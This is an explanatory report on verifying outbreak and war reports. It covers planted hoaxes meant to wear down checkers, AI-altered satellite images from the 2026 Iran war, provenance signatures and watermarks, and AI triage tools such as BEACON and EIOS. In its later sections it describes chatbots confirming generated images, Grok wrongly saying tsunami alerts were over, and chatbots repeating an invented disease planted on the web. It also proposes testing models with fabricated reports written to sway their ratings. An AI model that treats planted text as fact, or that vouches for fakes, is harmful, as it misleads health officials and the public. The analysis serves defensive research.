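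An attacker could exploit fatigue by planting false reports meant to be caught, so that checkers distrust the channel when a real event occurs. In the example above, 140 fakes would bring the channel's share of true reports down to 5%. If the office then stopped following up that channel, the next true report would go unread. Exposing the fakes would not help, because each exposure damages the channel's record.

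Laufer and Grupen think the VOICE spammers meant to undermine the hotline's legitimacy, which is close to deliberately using up its capacity to check reports. There seems to be no documented case of anyone doing this to a disease network before a real outbreak, though it would be hard to recognise afterwards.

The best protection is to judge the channel by independent sources instead of by the number of reports. If checkers trace all 140 fakes to one hoaxer and count them as a single false source, the channel's record is nine true reports out of 41, which is still 22%. This requires evidence that the fakes share an origin, which is harder to find when the hoaxer uses a language model to word each one differently.

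## Checking photographs, video and satellite pictures

A hoaxer can reword a false report many times without adding any evidence for it. A picture gives a checker more to work with, because they can compare it with the place it shows even when they can't reach anyone there.

Open-source investigators usually look for earlier copies of a picture, match it to a location, work out when it was taken, and compare it with pictures from another source. They have to judge separately whether the picture is genuine and whether the event took place. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, for example, people circulated fake pictures of a naval base and a gas complex that Iran had in fact attacked.

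### How investigators test a picture

A reverse image search comes first because it is quick. It looks for pictures that resemble the one in question, and an older copy with a different caption shows that someone has reused the picture. During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, the chatbot Grok identified newspaper photographs of National Guard troops asleep on a floor as scenes from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, an article by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, points out that a reverse image search would have corrected this error. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence either way, because neither a genuine new photograph nor a newly generated one has earlier copies.

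In the second step, geolocation, investigators compare the skyline, terrain, buildings and roads in a picture with maps, street photographs and satellite images until enough features match.

Chronolocation, or working out when an image was taken, relies on weather records, advertisements, building work and above all shadows. The length of a vertical pole's shadow is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 17 metres when it is at 30 degrees. Once investigators know the place, they can use a shadow's length and direction to work out the hour and narrow the date to two days in the year, one before midsummer and one after. Real measurements are rough, so the result is usually a range of hours and weeks.

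Satellite pictures allow a stricter check of when they were taken. Published figures called two-line elements describe each satellite's orbit, so anyone can calculate whether the satellite that supposedly took a picture was above the place at the stated time. Luke Fischer, who runs the imagery marketplace SkyFi, describes this check in the SpaceNews article *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*. It catches careless forgeries, but a forger can get around it by looking up a real pass and copying its time.

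The last step is to find a picture of the same place from another company or another kind of sensor, because someone who has altered one company's picture has no control over what another company's satellite recorded. Like a laboratory test of a rumoured patient, the second picture provides separate evidence. Radar satellites are one option, and they work at night and through smoke because they send out their own signal.

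### The Tehran Times radar and the Niamey airport

In the first days of the Iran war, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted two satellite pictures on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same image. One sign of the alteration was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*).

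Cars on a working base come and go, so two pictures taken a year apart would hardly ever show the same row. The matching cars showed that the picture had been copied. The altered picture also contained buildings that had changed shape and debris in repeating patterns. The post still drew more than 950,000 views.

Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and the *New York Times* published images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus that showed damage there. The Tehran Times picture was a fake with the wrong location, but that did not mean the base was unharmed.

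Other fakes from the same weeks contained cruder errors. A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had the mark of Gemini, Google's AI model, in one corner, and its smoke looked wrong for a view from orbit. Another showed the Ras Laffan refinery with several smoke plumes at nearly the same stage, because someone had copied one plume. A third supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft, but the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. A more patient forger would remove such errors, so their absence is no reason to trust a picture.

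After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, on 29 January 2026, images spread online that supposedly showed its main civilian terminal on fire. A photograph of the airport taken that day by GeoEye-1, a satellite belonging to the American imagery company Vantor (formerly Maxar), exposed them as fakes. Stephen Wood, who heads Vantor's news bureau, told SpaceNews that AI had produced the smoke and fire in the online images, and that they showed a different airport.

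Geolocation alone could have exposed that last mistake, since any older image of Niamey's airport would have been enough for the comparison. But only a picture taken after the attack could show whether the terminal had burned, and SpaceNews does not give the hour the satellite passed over.

### Impostor investigators

Some forgers now impersonate image analysts as well as faking images. DW found that the Ras Laffan fake came from an X account posing as MizarVision, a real company in Shanghai that analyses satellite images. The account had existed only since January, used the company's stolen logos and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and in February it had disowned every X account in its name.

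On the first day of the war, an account on X posted a colour picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled an image that Vantor had released earlier that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. The burning ship was real, but Wood concluded that someone had coloured the image with AI. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision, although an impostor probably posted it if the company has no account on X.

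Chopra reports that several such accounts have appeared and seem to undermine credible investigators. Checking for a familiar name is not enough to detect them, just as it was not enough in 2014, when a false Ebola report came from Yahoo News's own account. It is safer to check which accounts the investigator's own website lists.

The WITNESS staff recommend that investigators publish each step and source so that others can repeat the work. An impostor can copy the arrows, circles and logos of a real investigation, but readers can use the coordinates to check whether the buildings there match those in the picture.

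### What generated images weaken

Investigators can no longer assume, as they did for years, that a picture they can locate is more likely to be genuine, because a forger can start from a real picture of the place. This kind of forgery briefly became very easy on 30 July 2026, when Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on any place and type what they wanted to see there. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that its journalists easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. The open-source researcher Henk van Ess tried scenes including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and a nuclear plant in Iran, and the tool blocked none of them.

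Google withdrew the tool the next day and said it would work on stronger guardrails. The problem remains because other software can do the same thing in more steps, and the Tehran Times forger had not needed such a tool.

A fake made this way matches the location because the forger built it on the same map that investigators use for comparison. But it may still show the shadows, parked vehicles and half-finished buildings from the day the satellite took the original image. If the fake is given a later date, these details can show that the date is wrong, as the cars did in Bahrain.

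Video is harder to fake in this way, but investigators already disagree about some cases. On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media released what looked like security camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. Investigators matched the buildings, and one of them gave exact coordinates for two strikes. But AI detection experts found local blurring and an explosion that affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Geolocation confirmed the event, and nobody disputes that the strike took place or that it killed civilians, but the authenticity of the footage is still disputed. The Reuters Institute article warns that in such cases the danger is greatest when the doubtful video is the only source for some further claim.

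Chatbots can make geolocation worse. WITNESS staff generated a grainy video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested which crossing it showed without identifying it as artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both confirmed a generated picture of Times Square as genuine. Gemini correctly placed a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but placed it in Los Angeles when the user mentioned reading that it came from the fires there.

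They also tested the dating of pictures. They took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, used AI to restore the building in the image, and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. Gemini judged that the shadows fitted the stated hour. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that. These tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but a person who knew the town would have rejected the picture at once.

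| Step | What generated images change | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copies | A wholly generated picture has none | An altered picture may still match its original |
| Place | A fake built on a real image matches the place | A picture that matches no building there is false or mislabelled |
| Time | Forgers can add timestamps and redraw shadows or weather | Known changes to the site, the satellite's orbit, and details left over from the original |
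| Second source | Forgers can invent a supporting picture too | A picture obtained directly from another operator |

The second source has therefore become the most valuable of the four, but for much of 2026 it was the hardest to get in the Middle East.

### When satellite companies withhold pictures

The Californian company Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. On 6 March 2026, it announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 4 April it stopped releasing images indefinitely, and Shakil (2026) reports that the decision covered pictures taken since 9 March. The US government had asked all providers to do the same. Planet said it would make exceptions case by case for urgent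 needs or in the public interest. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies.

A missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, killing about 175 people, most of them children. Journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as a Tomahawk, an American missile. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to numerous news organisations. If the 14-day delay on satellite images had already applied, the first images of the damage would have come out on 14 March, and journalists would have had to wait two weeks to check President Trump's denial of American involvement against them.

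Carlos Gonzalez, who heads research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that the delay mainly makes his team less certain early on. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the blackout removes independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still disputing what happened.

Archived images can expose a fake made from an old picture. Researchers exposed the Tehran Times picture this way by 9 March, using an archived image that anyone could open. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised a report in *The Economist*, therefore goes too far in arguing that the hold left checkers no baseline to compare fakes with. But an archive cannot show what a base looked like yesterday, so it helps little against a fake that adds believable damage without leaving old details behind. It also cannot prove that a real picture is genuine when someone has called it fake.

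*The Washington Post* checked Iranian images that supposedly showed more than a hundred successful strikes on bases used by the United States and its partners. Iran had an obvious interest in exaggerating, so the reporters overlaid the images on the latest Planet satellite pictures they could get and on pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite with much lower resolution. The reporters located 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*).

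The comparison suggested that the images were genuine. The *Post* counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Ten of the structures appeared only in older Planet images, so Iran's selection was incomplete. A government can mislead with genuine pictures by choosing which ones to release, for instance by leaving out its misses.

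Bellingcat used Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, to map damage, and other reporters bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. For a report on strikes against oil depots in Tehran, one team combined weather satellite data on smoke and wind with geolocated videos. These methods show large changes well but can miss a hit on a single small radar. Sam Lair of the Middlebury Institute thought the main problem was that satellites passed over the same place too rarely.

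The European images were then delayed as well. On 26 May the United States asked the EU to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images by 24 hours (Council of the European Union, 2026). The EU agreed in a decision dated 13 July, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). A one-day delay is much shorter than two weeks, but it takes up at least a third of the period that Strick considers critical.

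SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet began to ease its restrictions in early July. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* opinion piece, says that access was only partly restored by November and that restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. In late November, Columbro's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) still described a drastic fall in the number of images available for this kind of verification.

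Planet restricted the pictures out of concern that Iran might use them to choose targets. Lair accepts this reason for the two-week delay, since pictures that old are of little use for aiming at troops, but not for an indefinite one. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran has its own satellite. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese firms, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the restrictions hurt journalists more than the Iranian military.

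### What automatic detectors can and cannot do

When there are fewer pictures for comparison, checkers may turn to software that examines the suspicious picture itself. Developers train a detector on many real and fake images until it learns features that separate them, and it then scores each new image. DW ran the supposed picture of Qatar's oil fields through one such detector, ImageWhisperer, which rated it as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence. DW warns that these tools are known for false positives, and it relied mainly on the visible Gemini mark.

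Detectors often learn the wrong features. A model may learn the warped shapes or characteristic traces of one image generator, and then fail when forgers switch to another. Traces also disappear when someone crops a picture, takes a screenshot of it or compresses it again. Common compression rounds off the fine detail that contains many of the traces, and social networks often compress pictures when users upload them. WITNESS staff warn that detectors also perform poorly on noisy and low-quality files, which are common in wars and epidemics.

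Satellite fakes add a problem of scale. A forger may change only a runway or one building and leave more than 99% of the picture authentic. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026) describes a dataset that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published on 5 August to test whether detectors can find the altered part. It contains 30 authentic and 30 manipulated satellite images, with a map of the changed pixels for each fake. The researchers made ten fakes by each of three methods:

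- They pasted a rectangle from one image into another, matched to the same ground scale.
- They cut out an object, such as a vehicle, building or helipad, and placed it somewhere plausible.
- They had an image generator draw an object into a chosen area at a realistic size.

The smallest pasted rectangles measure 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in all. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a detector that labelled every pixel genuine would be 99.97% correct and still miss the forgery. A useful score therefore has to measure how well the area the detector marks overlaps the area the forger changed.

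The Oak Ridge paper does not rank existing detectors, so it gives no evidence that they pass or fail this test. Its set of 30 fakes is also too small to measure precisely how often a detector catches them. If a detector caught 27, its true rate could lie anywhere between about 74% and 97%. All ten generated fakes came from the same software, so the set cannot show how well a detector handles an unfamiliar generator.

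A much larger collection, RSFAKE-1M, holds a million real and a million synthetic satellite images. The Oak Ridge researchers argue, however, that existing collections often consist of wholly generated images or contain visible flaws, which makes detection too easy. A detector that scores well on such a set may still miss a single false crater added to a real picture.

When most pictures are genuine, even a fairly good detector can flag more real ones than fakes, just as a loose screening rule in disease surveillance flags more false signals than outbreaks. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, an editor who discarded everything it flagged would throw away 95 real pictures along with 40 fakes. A detector is more useful for choosing which pictures a person examines first, or which part of a picture to examine.

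### Signed records and invisible watermarks

One newer method attaches a record to a file, and another marks the output of an image generator. Neither method relies on finding a forger's mistakes.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for provenance records, which are checkable statements about where a file came from and how people have changed it. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records facts such as the device, the time and the edits. It also calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one pixel of the file. It then signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.

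Software checks the picture by recalculating the hash, testing the signature against the signer's public key, and looking up whether a trusted authority issued the certificate. A valid result means that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene may still be fake, because a signing camera will sign a photograph of a film set or of a fake image on a computer screen.

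A signature is therefore only as reliable as the signer's honesty and security. Someone who steals a signing key can attach a valid record to any forgery. Once the theft is discovered, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same key, unless an independent time stamp proves they are older than the theft. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage.

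Whoever signs an image may also have forged it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) mentions that a Dutch company once sold the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. If the company had signed that image, the signature would have been valid. Wood of Vantor rightly argues that an unbroken chain of custody from the satellite to the customer shows that nobody outside the organisation has touched a picture, but it doesn't protect against tampering by the organisation itself.

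Google's image generators add an invisible watermark called SynthID by making small changes to pixel values that a matching detector can recognise. Because the mark is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot, which removes a C2PA record. AFP found SynthID in the fake picture of the painted aircraft.

| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | A signed statement of origin and edits | A hidden pattern that marks output from Google's AI |
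| Who can check it | Anyone with software that reads the standard | Users of Google's own tools, such as Gemini and Lens |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often still detectable, though heavy editing can destroy it |
| How it can mislead | A stolen key or a dishonest signer | A real photograph that someone has lightly edited with Google's AI |

When critics attacked its Google Earth tool, Google replied that every picture carried SynthID and that users with doubts could check with Gemini or Lens. The Federation of American Scientists says that researchers quickly disproved this, but does not explain how. It also objects that hardly anyone who sees a dramatic picture will check it.

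A picture that lacks either mark may be genuine or fabricated, since a forger can use a generator that adds no watermark, and most genuine photographs carry no C2PA record. Social media platforms have made little use of the C2PA standard, according to Beaty (2025) in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

Suppose 2% of genuine pictures reach a checker with a valid record and no fakes do. Every fake then lacks a valid record, but so do 98% of genuine pictures, so a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1.02. If 80% of genuine pictures arrived with records, a missing one would multiply the odds by five. Even then, treating a missing record as evidence of fakery would count against witnesses with old phones and people who remove identifying details for their own safety.

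### When people doubt real pictures

Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when the existence of fakes lets them dismiss inconvenient evidence as fake. Beaty applies the idea to emergencies. After a powerful earthquake off Russia in July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views while coastal communities around the Pacific were under real tsunami alerts. Grok also gave users the false information that the alerts were over. Beaty worries that people who have seen many such fakes will hesitate when a real warning comes.

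Governments can also use the existence of fakes to dismiss real pictures. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that they will now be more likely to call genuine satellite images fake. The Federation of American Scientists imagines a military that hits a school and then publishes a generated picture of the school undamaged. These are predictions and examples, and neither Beaty nor the federation measures how often people reject real pictures because fakes exist. But people already make such claims about outbreaks. As the 2026 Ebola emergency began, a social media post said that health workers in protective suits were actors on a film set.

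The chance of staging also makes real pictures weaker evidence, because it limits how much any picture can raise the probability that a rumour is true. With a 1% chance of staging, one picture could raise the probability of a rumour like those of 2004 to at most 97%. If cheap image generators raise that chance to 10%, the limit falls to 74%. Checkers then have good reason to ask for more evidence, which an honest witness with only one photograph may be unable to provide.

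An independent picture reduces this advantage, because anyone who denies the event must then explain away two sources. The restrictions on satellite imagery made such pictures unavailable. Under a 14-day hold, a real picture of the bombed school and a generated one with it intact could both circulate for two weeks before a new image from Planet showed which was real.

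## What AI now does in monitoring

Most signals reach monitoring staff as text, far more than they can read. Users of WHO's EIOS system complained of information overload, according to slides by Morgan (2025), who directs WHO's epidemic intelligence systems. Software has long done the first sorting, and since 2025 at least one network has also used a language model to write first drafts of its outbreak reports.

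### BEACON's model and its analysts

Boston University launched BEACON, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network, with Boston Children's Hospital in April 2025. HealthMap, the hospital's news-gathering system, scrapes the web and passes what it finds to a language model called PandemIQ Llama. Analysts in 13 countries, partner organisations and members of the public also send in observations. According to BEACON (2026), the network published 2,169 outbreak reports in its first year, about six a day, and human contributors supplied nearly half of them.

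The model extracts the main facts from each story, helps staff judge its severity, reliability, relevance and recency, and writes the first draft. Analysts verify the signal by searching online and sometimes talking to people in the region, then edit the draft, add context and publish it.

Accounts differ on whether checking comes before or after drafting. Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool Powered by AI* describes the model writing a report and an expert then reviewing it, all within minutes. A year later, Kennedy wrote in *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code* that specialists verify a signal and editors select it before the model drafts a report. Verifying first is safer, because someone who starts from a finished draft may check the prose instead of the event. A few minutes is also too short to get an answer from anyone near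 the patients. EpiCore's volunteers, who were quick by the field's standards, took a median of six hours to send a first reply.

### What the model's test scores measure

In *PandemIQ Llama*, Yang, Talaei and colleagues describe further training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 508,924 documents about infectious disease. About 93% of the text came from PubMed Central, an archive of research papers, and most of the rest came from health agencies and the US National Library of Medicine. Wikipedia, which the Louisiana hoaxers had edited in 2014, supplied only 0.2%. The training documents therefore include a great deal of careful writing about disease and presumably very few hoaxes. They stop at 15 April 2024, so the model learned nothing from them about diseases that emerged later.

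The main test of PandemIQ Llama used *BAND* (2023), a collection of 1,508 news articles, emails and alerts about outbreaks, with 30 questions on each. After further training on the task, PandemIQ Llama answered 86.1% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model tested, answered 79.2% correctly without that training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current general-purpose models might well match PandemIQ Llama's score.

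| Question about | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Host species | 98.7% |
| Disease | 93.1% |
| Symptoms | 88.8% |
| City | 83.3% |
| Number of cases | 73.4% |
| Standard code for the location | 56.1% |

One example in the collection, a story about tuberculosis in a Las Vegas neonatal unit, shows why case numbers are hard to identify. The story mentions "dozens" of positive tests, 977 people tested, 59 who showed indications of the disease and two who showed signs of being contagious. A reader has to decide which of these is the number of cases.

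In a second test, PandemIQ Llama sorted 4,500 news snippets into eight categories, such as outbreak reports, public health measures and research. Its F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (precision) and sensitivity (recall), averaged 79.8% across the categories and was 88.0% on outbreak reports.

Both tests measure how well a model understands what a text states, so a model that correctly extracted the disease, city and death toll from an invented report would get full marks. Yang, Talaei and colleagues do not report a test of the reliability rating, the rating most relevant to hoaxes. They warn that the model may invent facts and recommend that experts oversee its use.

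### EIOS version 2

WHO released the second version of EIOS to users at the end of September 2025 and launched it officially on 13 October. The new version can take in radio broadcasts, which software transcribes and translates, according to WHO (2025). This matters in places where few people publish news online.

WHO's announcement also mentions AI tools for analysis and signal detection, but gives little detail. An earlier WHO page, from when the version was still in development, said that the first release would concentrate on the interface and that the advanced AI functions would follow. It is therefore unclear how many of these functions analysts now have. The ones that page describes include:

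- a relevance score, learned from articles that analysts have labelled, which lets users filter out "noise"
- automatic alerts about unusual changes in the flow of reports
- summaries that cover a whole cluster of articles
- recommendations based on which articles other users found interesting

Summaries and recommendations could make a hoax harder to spot. A summary of ten articles may hide that nine of them copied the first. If one analyst opens a false report out of curiosity, the system could recommend it to others, and the extra attention would then raise its score.

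WHO's partners have also piloted tools for judging credibility. In 2022, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed an experimental misinformation detector that relied on style and tone (JRC's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022)). Such a detector could catch a ranting blog post, but a language model can now write any claim in the tone of a news agency, and a true account from a frightened villager may read like a rant.

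Choosing sources carefully is a more basic protection, but EIOS depends on a wide range of sources. It had 27,700 by January 2025, including more than 4,300 added in the previous year, according to EIOS (2025). It has included Telegram since July 2023 and Facebook again since July 2024. WHO's core team, its regional staff and users find new sources, and EIOS was planning to have users do more of the maintenance. Its review of the year contains no standard that a new source has to meet.

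In December 2023, Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, checked the 56 sources on its main EIOS list and found that only 35 were active. Inactive sources mostly lead to missed news, but someone could also buy a lapsed web address and publish under a name the system already accepts.

The system's strength is finding events early. According to EIOS, South Korea's disease control agency used the system to identify eight events an average of 20 days before official postings. Those eight were about 2% of the events it detected.

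### Other systems in use

India's National Centre for Disease Control uses Health Sentinel, which scans news in 13 languages, according to The Hitavada's *NCDC's AI tool helped issue over 5,000 alerts* (2025). The system combines machine learning with simpler methods to turn articles into structured records of events. *Health Sentinel* (2025) reports that the system had processed over 300 million articles since April 2022 and identified more than 95,000 separate health events. The centre's experts shortlisted about 3,500 of those events, or 4%, as potential outbreaks.

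The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) offers *episomer*, a tool that estimates how many social media posts on a topic to expect from a place on a given day. When the count is higher than expected, it emails staff, who then investigate. Coordinated accounts like those in the Louisiana hoax could set off such an alert.

| Step | BEACON | EIOS version 2 | Health Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
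| Collection | Software and human contributors | Software, including radio transcription | Software |
| Sorting | Model extracts facts and helps rate them | Keyword rules, users' filters and some AI | Software extracts events |
| Selection and checking | Analysts and editors | Users, then national authorities | Experts at the national centre |
| Release | Analysts publish an edited model draft | Each agency reports through its own channels | The centre alerts local agencies |

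In all three fields, people decide what to act on, but they can choose only from what the software shows them. Other agencies now depend on the same feeds.

### How one error could return as a second source

In November 2025, WHO's EIOS system began taking in BEACON's reports. Earlier that year it had stopped receiving new material from ProMED, which had started charging for subscriptions (EIOS (2025)). Human moderators run ProMED, while BEACON's reports begin as drafts by an AI model.

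Suppose the model reads the Las Vegas story and writes that 59 people are contagious instead of two, and the analyst who edits the draft misses the error. BEACON publishes the report and EIOS displays it near the original article, so a health officer in another country sees two items about the outbreak, one of them from a university. Boston University lists WHO's dashboard and situation reports among the material BEACON monitors, so if a WHO situation report then repeats the figure, BEACON can pick it up again with WHO as the apparent source.

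WHO's request to the national authorities should interrupt this loop, but the authorities might confirm that the outbreak is real without noticing the wrong number. There seems to be no published case of such a loop. If the model got the case count wrong in 27% of drafts, the same rate as in the test, and analysts caught 19 of every 20 mistakes, about 29 of the first year's 2,169 reports would still have gone out with a wrong count. This is a rough estimate, because the analysts' success rate is invented and a draft may be easier or harder to get right than a test question.

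An accurate BEACON report can also mislead someone who counts sources. The European Commission's *EIOS* (2020) lists HealthMap among the systems that EIOS connects. If that link still exists, one newspaper story could reach a user directly, through HealthMap, and through BEACON. A user who counted these as three sources would be more confident than one story justifies.

Duplication also occurs among national agencies. The UK Health Security Agency says it detects signals mainly through EIOS, and the Robert Koch Institute uses it as its main media-monitoring tool. If both agencies mention the same outbreak, they may have read the same article. Agencies also read one another's bulletins. The German team took one of the 20 signals in a two-week study from ECDC's daily threat report.

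Language models asked to combine sources could treat related reports as independent confirmation. *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* (2025) proposes a system that would connect a hospital's report of more respiratory cases, social media talk of an unknown illness, and a WHO request for information about unusual pneumonia. The system's imagined output refers to "multiple independent sources confirming rising cases". But WHO's request doesn't confirm any cases, and WHO may have sent it because of the posts, which may come from people who heard about the hospital.

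Yang, Shan and colleagues warn in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves, could amplify their own signals. They call for strict tracking of where each item came from, so that users can tell original reports from AI-generated ones.

To break the loop, each report would need to include, in machine-readable form, an identifier for every original item behind it, a note of which passages a model drafted, and a record of what a person checked and how. A label reading "written with AI" would not be enough, since it would not show where the figure of 59 came from. With the identifiers, EIOS could group items by origin and show the newspaper story and the BEACON report as one source. If a BEACON analyst had also telephoned the hospital, the record would show that call as new evidence. WHO's situation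 reports would have to include the same identifiers, or sources could not be traced through them.

BEACON's descriptions of its process do not mention such labels. If the newspaper story were itself invented, the labels would only prevent it from being counted three times.

### AI triage compared with human readers

Studies of AI triage, the first sorting of reports by relevance, suggest that software comes close to human performance on easy material. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), people and several models sorted news articles by whether they concerned the mpox epidemic. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human coders scored 0.82 in their first round and 0.97 in their second. Every model scored at least 0.8, though none matched the human coders.

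The most reliable model was DeBERTa, which is built to classify text rather than write it. Even a naive Bayes classifier, an old, simple method based on word frequencies, did better than the large generative models. A health agency may not need an expensive model for this step. The comparison slightly favours people, because one of the study's authors assigned the final labels.

In that collection, 64% of the articles were relevant, but hardly any are in a live feed. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured this at the Robert Koch Institute over two weeks in July 2023. An officer screened the usual list of 56 sources while an evaluator screened a wider list of more than 1,000.

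| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured, of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The wider list produced one more signal and was typically half a day faster. Its 80% sensitivity is probably an overestimate, because it was calculated from only the 20 signals that the team itself had reported.

Suppose a classifier passes 90% of relevant articles and wrongly passes 10% of the others. On the mpox collection, 94% of the articles it passed would be relevant. On the wider German list, if each signal appeared in one article, it would pass about 14 signals along with some 3,550 irrelevant articles. That would cut the reading by nine-tenths, but the officers' own short list found more signals with less reading. However, a short list leaves out unknown sources, such as the teachers' chat room that carried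 news of SARS.

Claims about time saved are less solid. OC Academy, a medical education site, reports an estimated 98% reduction in manual work from Health Sentinel. Discarding nearly all of 300 million articles saves reading, but the saving alone does not measure how many outbreaks were in the discarded articles.

Better figures exist for software that looks for unusual patterns in data. Yang, Shan and colleagues cite a comparison in which one kind of machine learning caught every outbreak, while fixed statistical thresholds caught 71% and gave warnings about five days later. They caution that when a language model is tested on past outbreaks, its training data may already include the outcomes. They recommend shadow testing, in which a new system runs beside the existing one on live data without sending alerts.

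### No test with planted reports

None of these evaluations includes deliberately false reports. The mpox study tested relevance, and a hoax about mpox would count as relevant. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* tested models on invented social media posts about outbreaks of conjunctivitis, an eye infection, but the posts were stand-ins for real ones. It scored the models on how well they identified features such as the outbreak's size and severity.

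Martín-Sánchez and colleagues came closest by defining validity as the extent to which EIOS articles are "free from hoaxes and surveillance artefacts", but they judged that the data would be hard to collect. Seven current and former officers then rated how much each of 12 measures mattered to their work. The evaluation covered the seven highest-rated measures, which did not include validity.

Shadow testing would be a good setting for such a trial. Testers could mix fabricated reports into the copied feed, including some written to influence the model's ratings, and record how many the model rated as reliable and how many the analysts then approved. They would need a fair number of fabricated reports, because even if analysts rejected all 50 planted reports, the true share getting through could be as high as 6%. The testers would also have to keep the fakes out of BEACON's published reports,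 because EIOS would pass them on to health agencies around the world.

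## How fabricated text misleads AI readers

Researchers have planted false pages to see whether AI systems would repeat them, though they tested chatbots and research tools, not disease surveillance networks. A language model may look up fabricated text while answering a question, learn from it during training, or follow an instruction in it. A defence against one of these often does nothing against the others. For example, deleting a false page from a news feed does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

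### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. They claimed that blue light from screens caused it and that its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how a claim travels from the web into a language model. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server, a website for studies that have not yet been peer reviewed.

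The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed university and city do not exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They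 suggested bixonimania after she ruled out the likelier conditions and mentioned long hours at a screen.

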